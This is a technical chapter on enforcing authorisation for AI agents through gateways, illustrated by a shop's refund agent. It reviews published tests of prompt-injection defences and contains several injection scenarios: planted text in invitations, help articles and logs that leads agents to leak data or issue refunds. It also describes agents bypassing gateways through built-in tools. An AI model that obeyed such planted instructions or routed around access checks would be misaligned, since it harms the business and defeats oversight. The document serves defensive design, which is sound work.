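Suppose North's manager decides that Ana should no longer issue refunds, and an administrator removes that right from the company's identity system. The decision rule now returns "deny" for every refund she requests. But the change protects North's money only if some component stops the next call. The administrator can test this:

1. Have Ana refund $1 on a test order by every route that leads to the payment system, and confirm that each one works.
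2. Remove her right to issue refunds.
3. Repeat the refund by every route.
4. Keep trying any route that still works, and record when it stops.

| Route to the refund | Why it might still work |
|---|---|
| Through the gateway | The gateway reuses an earlier "allow" |
| Straight to the refund server | The server accepts Ana's old token without consulting the gateway |
| A command on the agent's own machine | A configuration file there holds a payment key |
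| Through a second agent | The second agent uses its own rights |
| By hand in the payment system | Ana has a separate account there |

The first step matters because, without it, a route that never worked would look like a successful refusal. If any route stays open, Ana's permission is only a record for that route. *Chapter 4. Tool Gateway, Approval, and Audit Trail* makes the same distinction between "an executable access boundary" and "a row in an IAM table" (IAM is identity and access management).

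Even if the administrator finds every known route closed, there may be others. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, raised this problem with "tiger teams", groups that tested computers by trying to break into them. If a team found no way in, the security of the system was still unknown. The company therefore also needs a design that gives it some reason to expect no further routes.

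### Three requirements from 1972

Anderson wrote for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The main threat was a legitimate user who wrote a program to take control of the machine. As a defence, Anderson proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism that does this has to be tamper-proof, run every time, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

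A Honeywell computer of the period failed the second requirement. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But the program called the operating system for input and output, and the operating system mostly ran with that check switched off while it worked for the user. Counting the operating system as part of the checking mechanism did not help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to test completely.

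Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* included the second requirement among its design principles, under the name complete mediation. The system must check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. It also needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request.

| Requirement | What it means for the gateway | A common way to fail |
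|---|---|---|
| Tamper-proof | The agent cannot change the policy, the keys or the gateway's code | The policy file is on the agent's machine, where a command can edit it |
| Always invoked | Every route to a refund goes through a check | A "temporary" integration has its own payment key |
| Small enough to test | Short code applies fixed rules | A language model judges each call |

Kodathala meets the first requirement by running aiAuthZ on a separate machine that the agent has no credentials for. Many agents have their own permission prompts, but these run in the agent's process, so an attacker who controls that process also controls the prompts.

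The third requirement is the hardest to meet. The 54 requests counted earlier test the shops' rule, but not the code that parses a call, looks up an order or reads an approval. Mistakes in that code can go unnoticed for years because, as Saltzer and Schroeder explain, ordinary users rarely try improper routes. A gateway with a web server, a database and cryptographic libraries is unlikely to meet Anderson's standard in full, but the company can at least keep the code that makes the decision short and separate from the rest.

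A gateway that met all three requirements could still let Carla use a stolen login to act as Ana. Anderson's concept assumes that the system has identified its users correctly and that its hardware and communications are sound.

### Six places for the enforcement point

Surapani and colleagues compare six places where a company can put the enforcement point.

| Place | What it sees | What it can stop | What it misses |
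|---|---|---|---|
| Guard beside the model | The proposed tool and arguments | Calls on the normal path | Calls on any other path |
| Guard in the agent's runtime, the software that runs its steps | The task, earlier steps and sub-agents | Steps that do not fit the task | Anything outside that software |
| Wrapper around one tool | That tool's arguments | Forbidden values | Hidden side effects of the tool |
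| Gateway or tool server | The operation, the object and the token | Calls that policy or the token does not permit | The task, and any planted text behind the call |
| Sandbox, which restricts a program's access to its machine | Files, processes and network connections | Access to the machine or network | Whether a permitted email or refund is proper |
| The service that owns the data | The operation and the resource | Any call that reaches it | Often everyone except the holder of the credential |

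In an invented case, a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a planted instruction to email salary information to an outside address. The assistant then tries to send the email.

A guard beside the model can block the email, but it can't trace the request to the invitation unless other software supplies that information, and it misses the email if a sub-agent sends it by another path. A wrapper around the email tool can refuse outside addresses, but it can't distinguish this message from one the user wanted. A gateway at the email service receives a valid token and an outside address, so without more information it must either refuse all outside mail or let this message through. Only the guard in the runtime can connect the email to the invitation, but if a call bypasses that guard, only the email service can stop it.

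A check in the runtime can take the invitation into account, because the runtime handled its text, but it would miss emails sent by other programs. Every email passes through the service at the end, so a check there would cover them all, but it could use only the information that earlier programs attached to the call.

The runtime could attach a label indicating that the agent has just read untrusted text. The service can use this label safely, even if the runtime is compromised, as long as the label can only make the decision stricter. A compromised runtime could omit the label, but the ordinary rules would still limit what it could do.

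Surapani and colleagues recommend using several of these places together. If the shops had to start with one, it should be close to where refunds are paid. Without enforcement there, the company may pay a refund that nobody was entitled to issue, whereas without the context it may pay one that Ana was entitled to issue but did not want.

A gateway's design also affects what it can do with a request. *Authorizing MCP tool calls at the gateway or inside the proxy* (Baran, 2026) compares two products. One queries an external decision point and can only forward the request or refuse it. The other runs the check inside the program that forwards requests, so it can also change them, for instance by removing forbidden tools from the list the model receives. The caller then gets a normal response and may not know that a tool is missing, so the gateway has to log the removal.

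Baran also points out that the first product reads each request's body only up to a limit. If a `refund_bulk` call listed more orders than fit within that limit, the policy check would miss the last ones. The gateway should reject any call it cannot read in full.

### Agents that never consulted the gateway

Kodathala tested aiAuthZ with two agent runtimes that also had built-in tools for running commands, handling files and using the web. When those tools stayed on, the model used them to carry out the sensitive action, so no call reached the gateway and its policy had no effect. This could happen without any intent to evade the gateway, because the model had two tools for the same job and used the one outside the gateway.

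Kodathala offers three remedies, from weakest to strongest.

1. **Check the configuration.** A command-line program scans the settings of common runtimes and reports a failure if built-in tools overlap with the gateway's. It correctly passed a locked-down configuration and failed one with overlapping tools. But it only reads settings and does not block anything, so somebody could switch a tool back on an hour later. Kodathala advises running it with every software change.
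2. **Restrict the network.** The agent runs on an internal network whose only way out is the gateway, and it has no access to the host machine's files. A built-in web tool may still run, but it can't reach the payment system.
3. **Keep the credentials in the gateway.** The agent refers to a payment key by name, and the gateway inserts the real key only after it has allowed the call. A command that goes around the gateway has no key to use.

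The third remedy is strongest for the payment system because that service requires a key. It doesn't protect a customer list saved on the agent's machine, which a command can read without a key. A company with both kinds of data needs the second remedy too.

The third also changes what aiAuthZ does. By default, the gateway returns a decision and leaves the agent's runtime to carry out the call, so a faulty runtime could ignore a "deny". To use stored keys, the gateway has to forward the call itself.

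*AI Agent Gateway* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an open-source gateway from Tuskira. The agent sends a gateway key and the name of a profile, which lists permitted tools. If the profile permits the call, the gateway takes the real credential from an encrypted store and attaches it to the outgoing request. By default, the caller can choose any profile, so someone who stole a gateway key could pick the one with the most tools. An administrator can prevent this by tying the key to a profile.

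### Why a token must not travel further

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) bans passing tokens on, and its *Security Best Practices* gives reasons beyond limiting the use of a stolen token. At the shops, for example, the refund server would break this ban if it forwarded Ana's token to the payment system.

The payment system would have to accept a token meant for the refund server. Ana's agent has that token too, so it could call the payment system directly and bypass every limit in between. The payment system's log might also show Ana's client as the source of a request that the refund server sent, which would mislead anyone investigating it.

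The related rule that a server accepts only tokens issued for itself can stop the agent from bypassing the gateway. If the company issues Ana's token for the gateway alone, the refund server will reject it when the agent calls directly. The gateway has to obtain a second token for that server. This works only if the authorisation server can bind a token to a particular service, and Model Context Protocol (2026) notes that not all of them can.

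Some developers find the rule too burdensome. peteski22 (2025), in *MCP's identity crisis when security theatre meets enterprise reality*, complains of a "dogmatic rejection of token passthrough" and quotes a contributor who expected companies to struggle with an extra layer of OAuth. The issue report *Token passthrough violates MCP specification* records that rmcp-openapi-server forwards the client's token to the services behind it, and that obtaining its own tokens would raise several problems.

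Exchanging tokens adds work, particularly for a company whose older services accept only the tokens its staff already have. But forwarding a staff token gives the agent a credential that works without the gateway, so the agent could bypass the gateway's checks. If an older service cannot accept exchanged tokens, the gateway can use its own stored credential and record Ana's name in the log.

#### What the last service should check again

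The Coalition for Secure AI, according to Baran, requires authentication and authorisation at every hop and again at the final tool or data system. The refund service should check that:

- the token is valid, current and meant for this service;
- the order belongs to the shop in the token;
- the refund does not exceed what the customer paid, less any earlier refunds;
- any approval fits this call and nobody has used it.

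For the $100 rule, it should query the same decision point as the gateway instead of keeping its own copy.

The server should also check that a handle belongs to the user whose agent sends it. Since the July revision of the protocol, a server that needs to keep track of unfinished work gives the agent a handle, an identifier such as the number of a draft refund, which the agent sends back as an ordinary argument. If Carla's agent guessed Ana's number, a server that didn't check whose it was would continue Ana's refund for Carla. Model Context Protocol forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as proof of identity, and recommends storing each handle under the user's verified ID.

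### When part of the system fails

If the decision point does not respond, the gateway must fail closed, meaning it refuses the refund. Baran cites the Coalition's guidance that gateways for highly capable agents must fail closed and have a safe fallback, such as returning the work to a person or halting the agent.

Suppose the decision point is down for two hours and North's manager issues urgent refunds by hand in the payment system. This fallback is sensible, but it bypasses the gateway, and complete mediation still applies during recovery. The manual route therefore needs its own login, limit and log. When the outage ends, the company should close the route and run the permission test again.

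Other failures produce no error message. If a company runs several copies of its gateway, Kodathala warns that they must share one store of used message numbers. If each copy kept its own, an attacker could send a signed message to one copy and replay it to another. Similarly, two copies with separate approval records could each accept the manager's single approval for $400. Sending the same approved call to both copies at once would reveal the fault.

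### Cached decisions and late revocations

An agent may make hundreds of calls in a session, and Surapani and colleagues estimate that a full policy check could take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Reusing earlier decisions saves that time, but Saltzer and Schroeder advised scepticism in 1975 because the system has to update every saved decision when somebody's authority changes. At the shops, a saved "allow" could also be wrong because Ana has reached the limit on total refunds or has already used the approval.

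Caching decisions also saves little time. Kodathala measured at most 0.03 milliseconds for a policy evaluation inside aiAuthZ and cites a median of 53 milliseconds for a competing design that queries a cloud service. The model calls in the same tests took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds, so even the slower check would add less than 5% to the shortest call. For refunds, the gateway should make a new decision every time and cache only facts that rarely change, such as which shop owns an order.

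If the company does cache decisions, the longest delay before a revocation takes effect at the gateway is

*D* = *s* + *c*,

where *s* is the longest time the gateway can take to learn of the change and *c* is the longest time it reuses a decision. If the gateway copies the staff directory every 5 minutes and keeps decisions for 10, Ana could go on issuing refunds for up to 15 minutes. A service that checks only her token could accept it until it expires. The fourth step of the permission test measures these delays, which is useful because the configured times are not always the real ones.

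A call may also be running when the revocation arrives. Surapani and colleagues propose a test in which a user lets an agent query a database for an hour but withdraws permission after 45 minutes. Queries before minute 45 must succeed, a query at minute 50 must fail, and the company needs a rule for any query still running at minute 45.

Saltzer and Schroeder saw no general answer to what should happen when permission is revoked during an operation. Letting the user finish may expose sensitive data, but stopping at once may cause serious disruption. The rule can depend on the operation. A single refund should finish, because stopping partway could leave the payment in an unknown state. `refund_bulk` should check permission before each order. An export of customer records should stop immediately, since every further record adds to the harm.

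### One gateway with every key

Before a company installs a gateway, its keys are often in many places. Pogorelec describes teams that copy them into each agent's configuration on every laptop and build server, where anyone who obtains a file obtains its keys. Moving the keys to the gateway removes those copies, but it also lets one machine act for everybody. Kodathala concedes that an attacker who fully controls the gateway defeats the design.

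Saltzer and Schroeder recommended keeping shared mechanisms to a minimum, because every user relies on them and a mistake in one can harm all users. The company can limit that harm by giving each stored key as few permissions as possible. The refund key, for example, should not be able to change prices. Separate credentials for each tenant would confine some thefts to one shop. The payment system can also set its own daily cap on refunds, which an attacker who had compromised the gateway could not raise.

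The company can also keep the keys in a separate service, as Snap does for outside products. An attacker who breaks into the gateway then can't copy the keys, but can still use them if the service adds a key to any call the gateway forwards. The separation protects the keys better if the service first verifies for itself who made the request.

On balance, central storage is the better choice for most companies because they can guard and update one machine more easily than several hundred laptops. It is a poor choice if nobody has time to look after that machine.

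### What the log has to connect

*Chapter 4. Tool Gateway, Approval, and Audit Trail* gives four questions that an audit record has to answer. For the $400 lamp refund, the answers might be:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who started the action? | Ana, through the support agent, in request `req-5127` |
| Who allowed it? | Version 31 of the policy, with an approval from North's manager |
| Under which identity did it leave the system? | The refund server, with its own token for the payment system |
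| What did it do? | The payment system returned $400 to the original card, as payment `pay-8810` |

The third answer is easy to lose because the refund server uses its own token, so the payment system's log may not mention Ana. The gateway should therefore send `req-5127` with the call, and each service should store it. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person in all their systems. They caution that such industry surveys can be biased, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

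The gateway should log the decision before it releases the call and add the result afterwards. If it cannot log the decision, it should hold the refund. If a log entry has no result, somebody has to look up the call's outcome.

A detailed log can also leak private data. By default, Tuskira's demonstration setup stores up to 1 MiB of each model request and each response, including any private text. aiAuthZ encrypts the contents of its log entries and can erase those contents after a set period while keeping a record that a decision took place.

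#### Hash-chained logs and their limit

Someone who breaks into the gateway may want to remove the evidence. Kodathala's log makes this harder by linking each entry to the one before it. The hash of entry *n* is

*h*<sub>n</sub> = SHA-256(*h*<sub>n−1</sub>, *n*, *record*<sub>n</sub>).

If an attacker changes the amount in entry 50 from $400 to $40, the entry no longer matches its hash. Replacing that hash breaks the link to entry 51, because the link was computed from the old hash. A verification program recalculates the chain from the start and reports the first break. A deleted entry also leaves a gap in the numbering.

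But an attacker who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate every hash from entry 50 onwards, and the new chain will be consistent. Cutting entries off the end also leaves a valid, shorter chain. To detect either change, the company has to regularly copy the latest hash to a place where the gateway can add records but not change existing ones. If it does this every hour, an attacker can rewrite at most the last hour of entries undetected. Saltzer and Schroeder also doubted that records of a break-in could be relied on, since a clever attacker can undo the traces.

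The chain also cannot show whether an entry was true when the gateway wrote it, or whether a refund is missing because it never passed through the gateway. The company can compare the gateway's log with the payment system's own list of refunds every day. Any refund without a matching log entry needs an explanation, and most likely it took a route around the gateway that nobody tested.

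## What tests show, and which harmful calls still pass

Even if the daily comparison finds no unexplained refunds and every call goes through the gateway, some harmful calls will still pass because the policy permits them. Published tests help show which ones, but their results depend heavily on the policy each researcher chose.

### Fifteen models and eight attacks

Kodathala tested 15 language models on eight attack scenarios adapted from *Agents of Chaos*, each of which offered the model a set of dangerous tools. Each model faced each scenario five times, with settings that varied the randomness of its output. Kodathala counted a scenario as refused only if the model avoided the dangerous call in all five runs. A model with a 50% refusal rate therefore made the dangerous call at least once in four of the eight scenarios, but not necessarily in half its runs.

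| Model | Scenarios refused | Refusal rate | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | 1 of 4 | 25% | $0.0005 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 of 8 | 38% | $0.0004 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 8 | 50% | $0.0059 |
| Opus 4.8 | 4 of 8 | 50% | $0.0095 |
| Sonnet 5 | 6 of 8 | 75% | $0.0046 |
| Fable 5 | 8 of 8 | 100% | $0.0088 |

Qwen3 Max completed only four scenarios because its provider limited the number of requests. The other nine models refused between 38% and 75% of scenarios. Price was a poor guide to refusal rates, since Opus 4.8 cost about 20 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro and refused only one more scenario.

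Of the 116 combinations of model and scenario, 44 produced a dangerous call, and aiAuthZ blocked all 44. It blocked them because Kodathala had registered the caller as a non-owner and the policy reserved the dangerous tools for owners. Kodathala acknowledges that any gateway with that rule would have had the same score. The test also had no calls from owners, so it could not show whether the gateway blocks legitimate calls.

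The test shows that the models behaved very differently, but that this did not change what the tool allowed. A company could therefore switch to a cheaper model without changing who can run a dangerous command. A content-safety classifier would have been a weak substitute for authorisation, because it flagged only four of the eight attacks and the other four read like ordinary requests.

In a separate test, Kodathala hid one instruction to send data out in the middle of a harmless log and lengthened the log from about 500 to 48,000 tokens (word fragments). DeepSeek V4 Pro refused at the shortest length but attempted the call at every longer one. The gateway blocked all 12 attempts by the five models in this test. It checks the caller and the call, so the length of the surrounding text doesn't affect its decision.

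### A model that refuses every attack

Fable 5 refused everything, so a company that uses it might ask why it needs a gateway at all.

Eight scenarios with five runs each make only 40 runs. If the runs were independent, a model that failed 7% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 40. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) cites a larger test, a contest with 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, in which every model complied with some attacks, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. At 0.5%, someone who sent 1,000 planted instructions to North's support address could expect about five to work.

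Refusing attacks also doesn't stop calls that result from honest mistakes. When Carla types 4417 instead of 4471, even a model that resists every attack would write the call, because her request contains nothing suspicious and the model has no verified record of which shop she works for.

The objection is stronger for a personal assistant with one user, where there is no Carla. Kodathala's next test gives it some support.

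### The payee list in AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a public benchmark that plants instructions in the data an agent reads while it works on a user's task. Kodathala tested Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with 20 combinations of task and planted instruction under each condition. The gateway's main rule was a list of known payees. The attacker's account resembled a real payee's but was not on the list.

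The gateway blocked seven calls that would have helped the attacker, including payments, changes to scheduled payments and two password changes. Checking the user's identity did not block any of them, because the planted instruction was carried out in the user's own session. Kodathala attributes the blocks to the payee list and notes that any gateway with the same list would have blocked the same calls.

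Success on ordinary tasks fell from 100% to 80% for both models because the list also stopped a legitimate first payment to a new payee. That one payment accounts for the whole drop, so there were probably only five ordinary tasks, and the drop could be quite different at another company. Holding a first payment for approval would be less disruptive than refusing it.

No attack succeeded against either model even without a defence, so the gateway could not measurably improve safety on these tasks. It also made the agents less useful. With spotlighting, a defence that marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, two of 20 attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded, though 20 is too small a sample to give a reliable rate.

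Users' tasks often went unfinished even when the attacks were resisted. Under attack, Fable 5 completed none of the tasks, with or without the gateway, while Gemini 3 Flash completed 60% without a defence and 40% with the gateway.

### A contest with a $5,000 prize

Uchibeke reports on a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into transferring money. The Open Agent Passport (OAP) checked every transfer the agent requested. By March 2026, the contest had produced 4,437 decisions in 1,151 sessions.

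| | Permissive policy | Restrictive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Decisions by OAP | 586 | 1,911 |
| Successful attacks | 588 (74.6%) | 0 |

(Seven of the 588 successes date from before the organisers had fully connected OAP, which is why there are more successes than decisions.)

Both levels used the same model and interface. Under the permissive policy, the model declined to request a transfer in 202 attempts, and OAP allowed 581 of the 586 transfers that people persuaded the model to request. Under the restrictive policy, people still persuaded the model to request transfers, but OAP refused every one. The change of policy therefore shows that a gateway can block a transfer even when someone has persuaded the model to request it.

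The test shows much less about how good the restrictive policy was. Uchibeke describes that policy as having no capabilities and a limit of $0. An agent with those settings cannot be tricked into a transfer, but it cannot pay a bill either. Elsewhere in the paper, Uchibeke says the policy permitted transfers to approved recipients within set limits, which contradicts the first description. A test of that policy would have been far more useful.

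Several settings also changed together, including the permitted recipients and the amounts, so the comparison cannot show which one mattered. Participants chose their own level, and the prize drew some of the more persistent attackers to the hardest level. Nobody played a legitimate customer, so there is no count of legitimate payments refused. The contest had three intermediate levels, and a company would learn more from results for a policy that allowed some payments and refused others than from results for either extreme.

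### How long a decision takes

aiAuthZ decides much faster than OAP, which queries a remote registry. The obvious explanation is that a local check avoids the network, but Uchibeke's own measurements do not support it.

| Design | Decision time | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Kodathala's aiAuthZ | 0.006 to 0.030 ms | The gateway's own work |
| Muruaga's session checks | 0.05 ms median | Six checks in one program on an idle laptop |
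| OAP, remote registry | 53 ms median | Server time, without the trip to the server |
| OAP, local | 174 ms median | A local check that starts a new Python process |

OAP was slower locally than remotely because of how its local version starts up. Of the remote version's 53 milliseconds, about 20 go on looking up the passport, 15 on the policy, 10 on signing the decision and the rest on handling the web request. The client's network time is extra. aiAuthZ also runs on a separate machine, so its 0.03 milliseconds leaves out a similar network delay.

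A company that wants to compare the two designs should time the whole trip from the agent to the decision and back.

### An injection that uses Ana's own authority

When Ana asks about returns, the agent reads a help article that contains a planted instruction to refund order 4420. A refund of $100 or less still gets through, because every field in the request record is correct.

#### Comparing the call with the request

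The company could compare each call with what Ana asked for. Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, built a gateway for AgentDojo with two such rules. The destination of a payment or message must appear in the user's request or in the organisation's directory, which the gateway compiles before any planted text reaches it. For certain risky actions, such as deleting something or changing a password, the user's request must contain a matching word.

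The gateway blocked 88.9% of the attackers' goals that involved a side effect and left 91 of 97 ordinary tasks unaffected. Ali and colleagues replayed the benchmark's recorded calls without a live model, so the result does not show what an agent would try after a refusal. An attacker might also reach the same goal with different calls.

At the shops, a rule requiring Ana to name the order would stop the refund on order 4420. It would also stop the agent from acting on her request to refund every late order under $20, because that request names no order. She would have to confirm a list of orders first.

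#### A policy for each task

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use a language model to write a policy for each task. Ana's question about returns might produce a policy that permits only reading articles. After each tool result, the model can propose an update. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the two policies. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only when

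*A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*.

Any other update needs approval. If text planted in the help article leads the model to add refunds to the policy, the solver detects that the new policy allows more than the old one, so the text cannot widen the agent's permissions unnoticed.

With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the rate of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues approved every policy expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so the low rates must have come mostly from the policies the model wrote. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the rate on AgentDojo fell to zero.

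The 39.9% baseline is high compared with newer models. With Claude Sonnet 4, 6.8% of the attacks succeeded without a defence and 0.5% succeeded with Progent, so a company using a recent model has less to gain from Progent.

The method requires extra processing by a second model after each tool result, and 6% of the updates on AgentDojo were expansions that would need approval. That is a small share, but people tend to approve such requests too readily. Progent also depends on how precisely the user describes the task. If Ana asks for a refund on order 4417, a refund on 4420 does not fit the policy. If she asks the agent to deal with the refund requests in the inbox, the policy has to allow refunds that customers request by email, so an attacker could email a request that the policy allows.

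### Permitted calls that combine into a leak

Suppose the company gives Ana's agent a tool that reads North's customer list and another that sends email. Ana needs both for her job. A planted instruction makes the agent read the list and then email it to a stranger. Ana could properly make each call on its own, so a gateway that judges calls one at a time lets both through. Surapani and colleagues list the lack of limits on combined actions among the main gaps in existing systems.

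#### Remembering what the session has done

Muruaga's gateway records the kinds of action a session has performed. It also has a list, *X*, of pairs that must not occur together, such as reading customer data and sending something outside the company. It refuses any call that would complete a pair in *X*.

Suppose *X* is complete, meaning that every harmful outcome requires at least one pair in it. Then no series of permitted calls can produce a harmful outcome, because the gateway refuses whichever call would complete a pair. This also assumes that the gateway decides calls one at a time. If the read and the email arrived together, each check could find an empty history and allow its call.

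A longer sequence of actions might avoid every listed pair. For example, the agent could read the list, copy it into a shared file and send a colleague a link to the file. Muruaga therefore also allows rules about sequences of three or more actions.

In AgentDojo, Muruaga inserted the attacker's call directly after the agent's first legitimate call, so that the test of the gateway didn't depend on whether the model resisted the attack. The other benchmark, InjecAgent, supplied the attack calls in advance.

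| Attack | Succeeded without the gateway | Succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out (AgentDojo) | 75–100% | 0% |
| Deleting things (AgentDojo) | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Changing records (AgentDojo) | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| Stealing data (InjecAgent) | 100% | 0% |
| A single harmful call (InjecAgent) | 100% | 60.4% |

The session history accounts for most of the zeros. A different rule, which compares actions with a purpose declared at the start, reduced deletions and record changes. History does little against an attack that uses a single harmful call, such as the refund on order 4420, because there is no earlier action to combine it with.

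The zeros also depend on which pairs are listed in *X*. When Muruaga removed one pair, 39.9% of the attempted data thefts in InjecAgent succeeded. A company that overlooks a combination has no protection against it, and the gateway will not report the omission.

With these checks in place, Claude Sonnet 4.6's task success rate under attack fell by 8.6 percentage points when the test simulated a person who granted approvals, and by 13.9 points when the gateway refused every call that needed approval. This is a substantial drop for an office assistant, though perhaps an acceptable one for an agent that can reach every customer's address.

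Muruaga also gives each session a budget, for example for irreversible actions. A sub-agent inherits what its parent has already used, so the support agent cannot get a fresh budget by passing work on. Two sub-agents that start together need a shared count. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who wants one item and an agent that asks two other agents to buy it. Each buys one, within its own limit, so the user receives two.

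The history ends with the session, so Muruaga's gateway would allow an agent to save the customer list in its memory on Monday and email it on Tuesday. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement. It marks a session for untrusted text, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something, and no session may combine all three. Each mark remains even after the agent gives up the permission that caused it, and sub-agents inherit the marks. The agent cannot clear them by opening a new session, because only a user's new task starts one. But the company still has to discard the agent's memory when the session ends, and the marks do not follow data that the agent has passed to an unrelated program.

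#### Following the data

A history-based rule can block harmless calls. Once Ana's agent has read the customer list, it cannot email anybody outside the company, even to send the returns policy. Information-flow control tracks the data instead. Software labels the customer list and copies the label to anything derived from it, so the gateway can refuse an email that contains the list and allow one that contains only the returns policy.

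Zhou and Zhang describe two systems that track how data flows into tool calls. CaMeL uses one part to plan the task and another to process untrusted data. Its interpreter records which values depend on which, so CaMeL can check where each argument came from before a tool call runs. Fides tracks labels for how confidential data is and how far to trust it. Either system would block a planted refund if its policy prohibited refunds based on an order number from a help article.

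Labelling data and handling exceptions both take work. Somebody has to label every source correctly, and trusted code has to label each tool's results. The company also needs rules for releasing restricted data, because a courier, for example, needs the customer's address. The task stops if those rules are too tight, and restricted data leaks despite having a valid label if they are too loose.

Muruaga compared rules based on session history with a simple simulation of information-flow control. In InjecAgent, 1.7% of attempted data thefts succeeded under the simulation and none under the history rules. Single harmful calls succeeded about equally often, at 59.2% and 60.4%. The simulation kept only one sensitivity level for the whole session, so it could not distinguish the returns policy from the customer list. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about CaMeL or Fides, which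 can make that distinction.

### When Ana has more rights than she needs

Suppose Ana filled in for North's manager last summer, and nobody has since removed her right to change prices. The company now lets the agent change prices too. Because both have the right, the intersection rule lets the agent change prices when it acts for Ana, and text hidden in an article can lead it to cut a lamp's price to $1. The call passes even though the gateway has identified Ana correctly and applied the rights in the company's records.

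Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, limit the damage by giving an agent only the permissions for its current task. Their system works like this:

1. It groups an application's tools by the OAuth scopes that cover them. A scope that covers more tools counts as more sensitive.
2. The agent submits a plan for the user's request.
3. An optimisation program finds the least sensitive set of scopes that covers the plan.
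4. The system asks the user to grant any scope in that set that the agent does not already have.
5. It checks every call against the granted scopes and keeps the user's credentials away from the agent.

MiniScope's optimiser was better than language models at choosing the smallest set of permissions for a request. When Zhu and colleagues asked models to do this, commercial models succeeded for 70–83% of requests and open ones for 20–34%. MiniScope added 1–6% to an agent's running time. The researchers also found six real connectors with more permissions than they needed.

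In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope prompted for confirmation at a rate of 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user. A language model generated the requests, so real users might see more or fewer prompts.

MiniScope does not prevent misuse within a granted scope. If Ana's task needs the refund scope, that scope also permits a planted refund on another order. There may also be more than one smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss this. If two sets are both sufficient and each contains a permission the other lacks, the choice depends on how the company weighs the two.

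The agent's plan also limits how small the set of permissions can be. Zhou and Zhang compare an agent that processes approved records locally with one that sends a larger dataset to an outside service. An optimiser given only the second plan would grant every permission that plan requires, even if the first would have produced an equally good report. They propose looking for an adequate plan within the agent's current permissions before requesting more. This requires extra planning and a definition of "adequate".

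Narrowing the agent's permissions does not affect what Ana can do by hand. The company still has to remove her old right, which an expiry date on the temporary role would have done automatically. But with expiry dates, people lose roles they still need whenever a manager forgets to renew them.

### When an attribute is wrong

Ana transfers to South, but the staff directory lists her at North for another week. Her token still carries North's tenant value. The gateway compares it with the owner of order 4417, finds a match and lets her refund an order at a shop where she no longer works.

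Ali and colleagues generated 2,000 artificial requests, including 1,093 attacks, and added one layer of checks at a time. Averaged over ten such sets, a full policy stopped 6.2 percentage points more attacks than role-based rules, and most of that gain came from the tenant comparison alone. Against rules that already compared tenants, the full policy stopped only 2.3 points more attacks and wrongly refused about 4% of legitimate requests. The size of the gain depends on how many cross-tenant attacks the researchers included. They also assumed that every role and tenant value was correct, so the test measures the checks but not the accuracy of the records they rely on.

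Labels on tools can be wrong too. In Agent Security Bench, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks got past Muruaga's gateway because the test labelled two data-export tools as writing data when they sent it out. With the correct labels, an existing rule would have blocked all 60. Checking every tool's label by hand is slow, but a company with a few dozen tools can do it, provided somebody repeats the check when a tool changes.

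A harmful call can also pass when a correct restriction never reaches the tool. In Zhou and Zhang's example of the summary for Alice, the agent's credential says only that it may send mail, so the mail service would check the credential correctly and still deliver the summary to Bob. Zhou and Zhang propose that each tool come with a description of the data it can send, the possible recipients and the changes it can make, so that a program can compare these effects with the policy. The description has to stay accurate, because if it omits an effect, the program can wrongly allow a call.

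Some attributes do not exist until the call has run. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* describes an agent that may spend $20 on a read-only server. The price, payment and delivery are all correct, but the server comes with an administrator's credential. The paper proposes holding each new resource in quarantine until trusted software has checked with the provider what the resource can do. In trials with prepared cases, the design accepted all 20 safe sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. It requires reliable evidence from providers and rejects any resource whose powers remain unclear, so a provider with poor records would be unusable.

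Nothing comparable will catch the mistake about Ana's transfer, because the gateway can compare her token only with the directory. The company could check the directory against payroll every night. If payroll listed the right shop, the error would last a day instead of a week.
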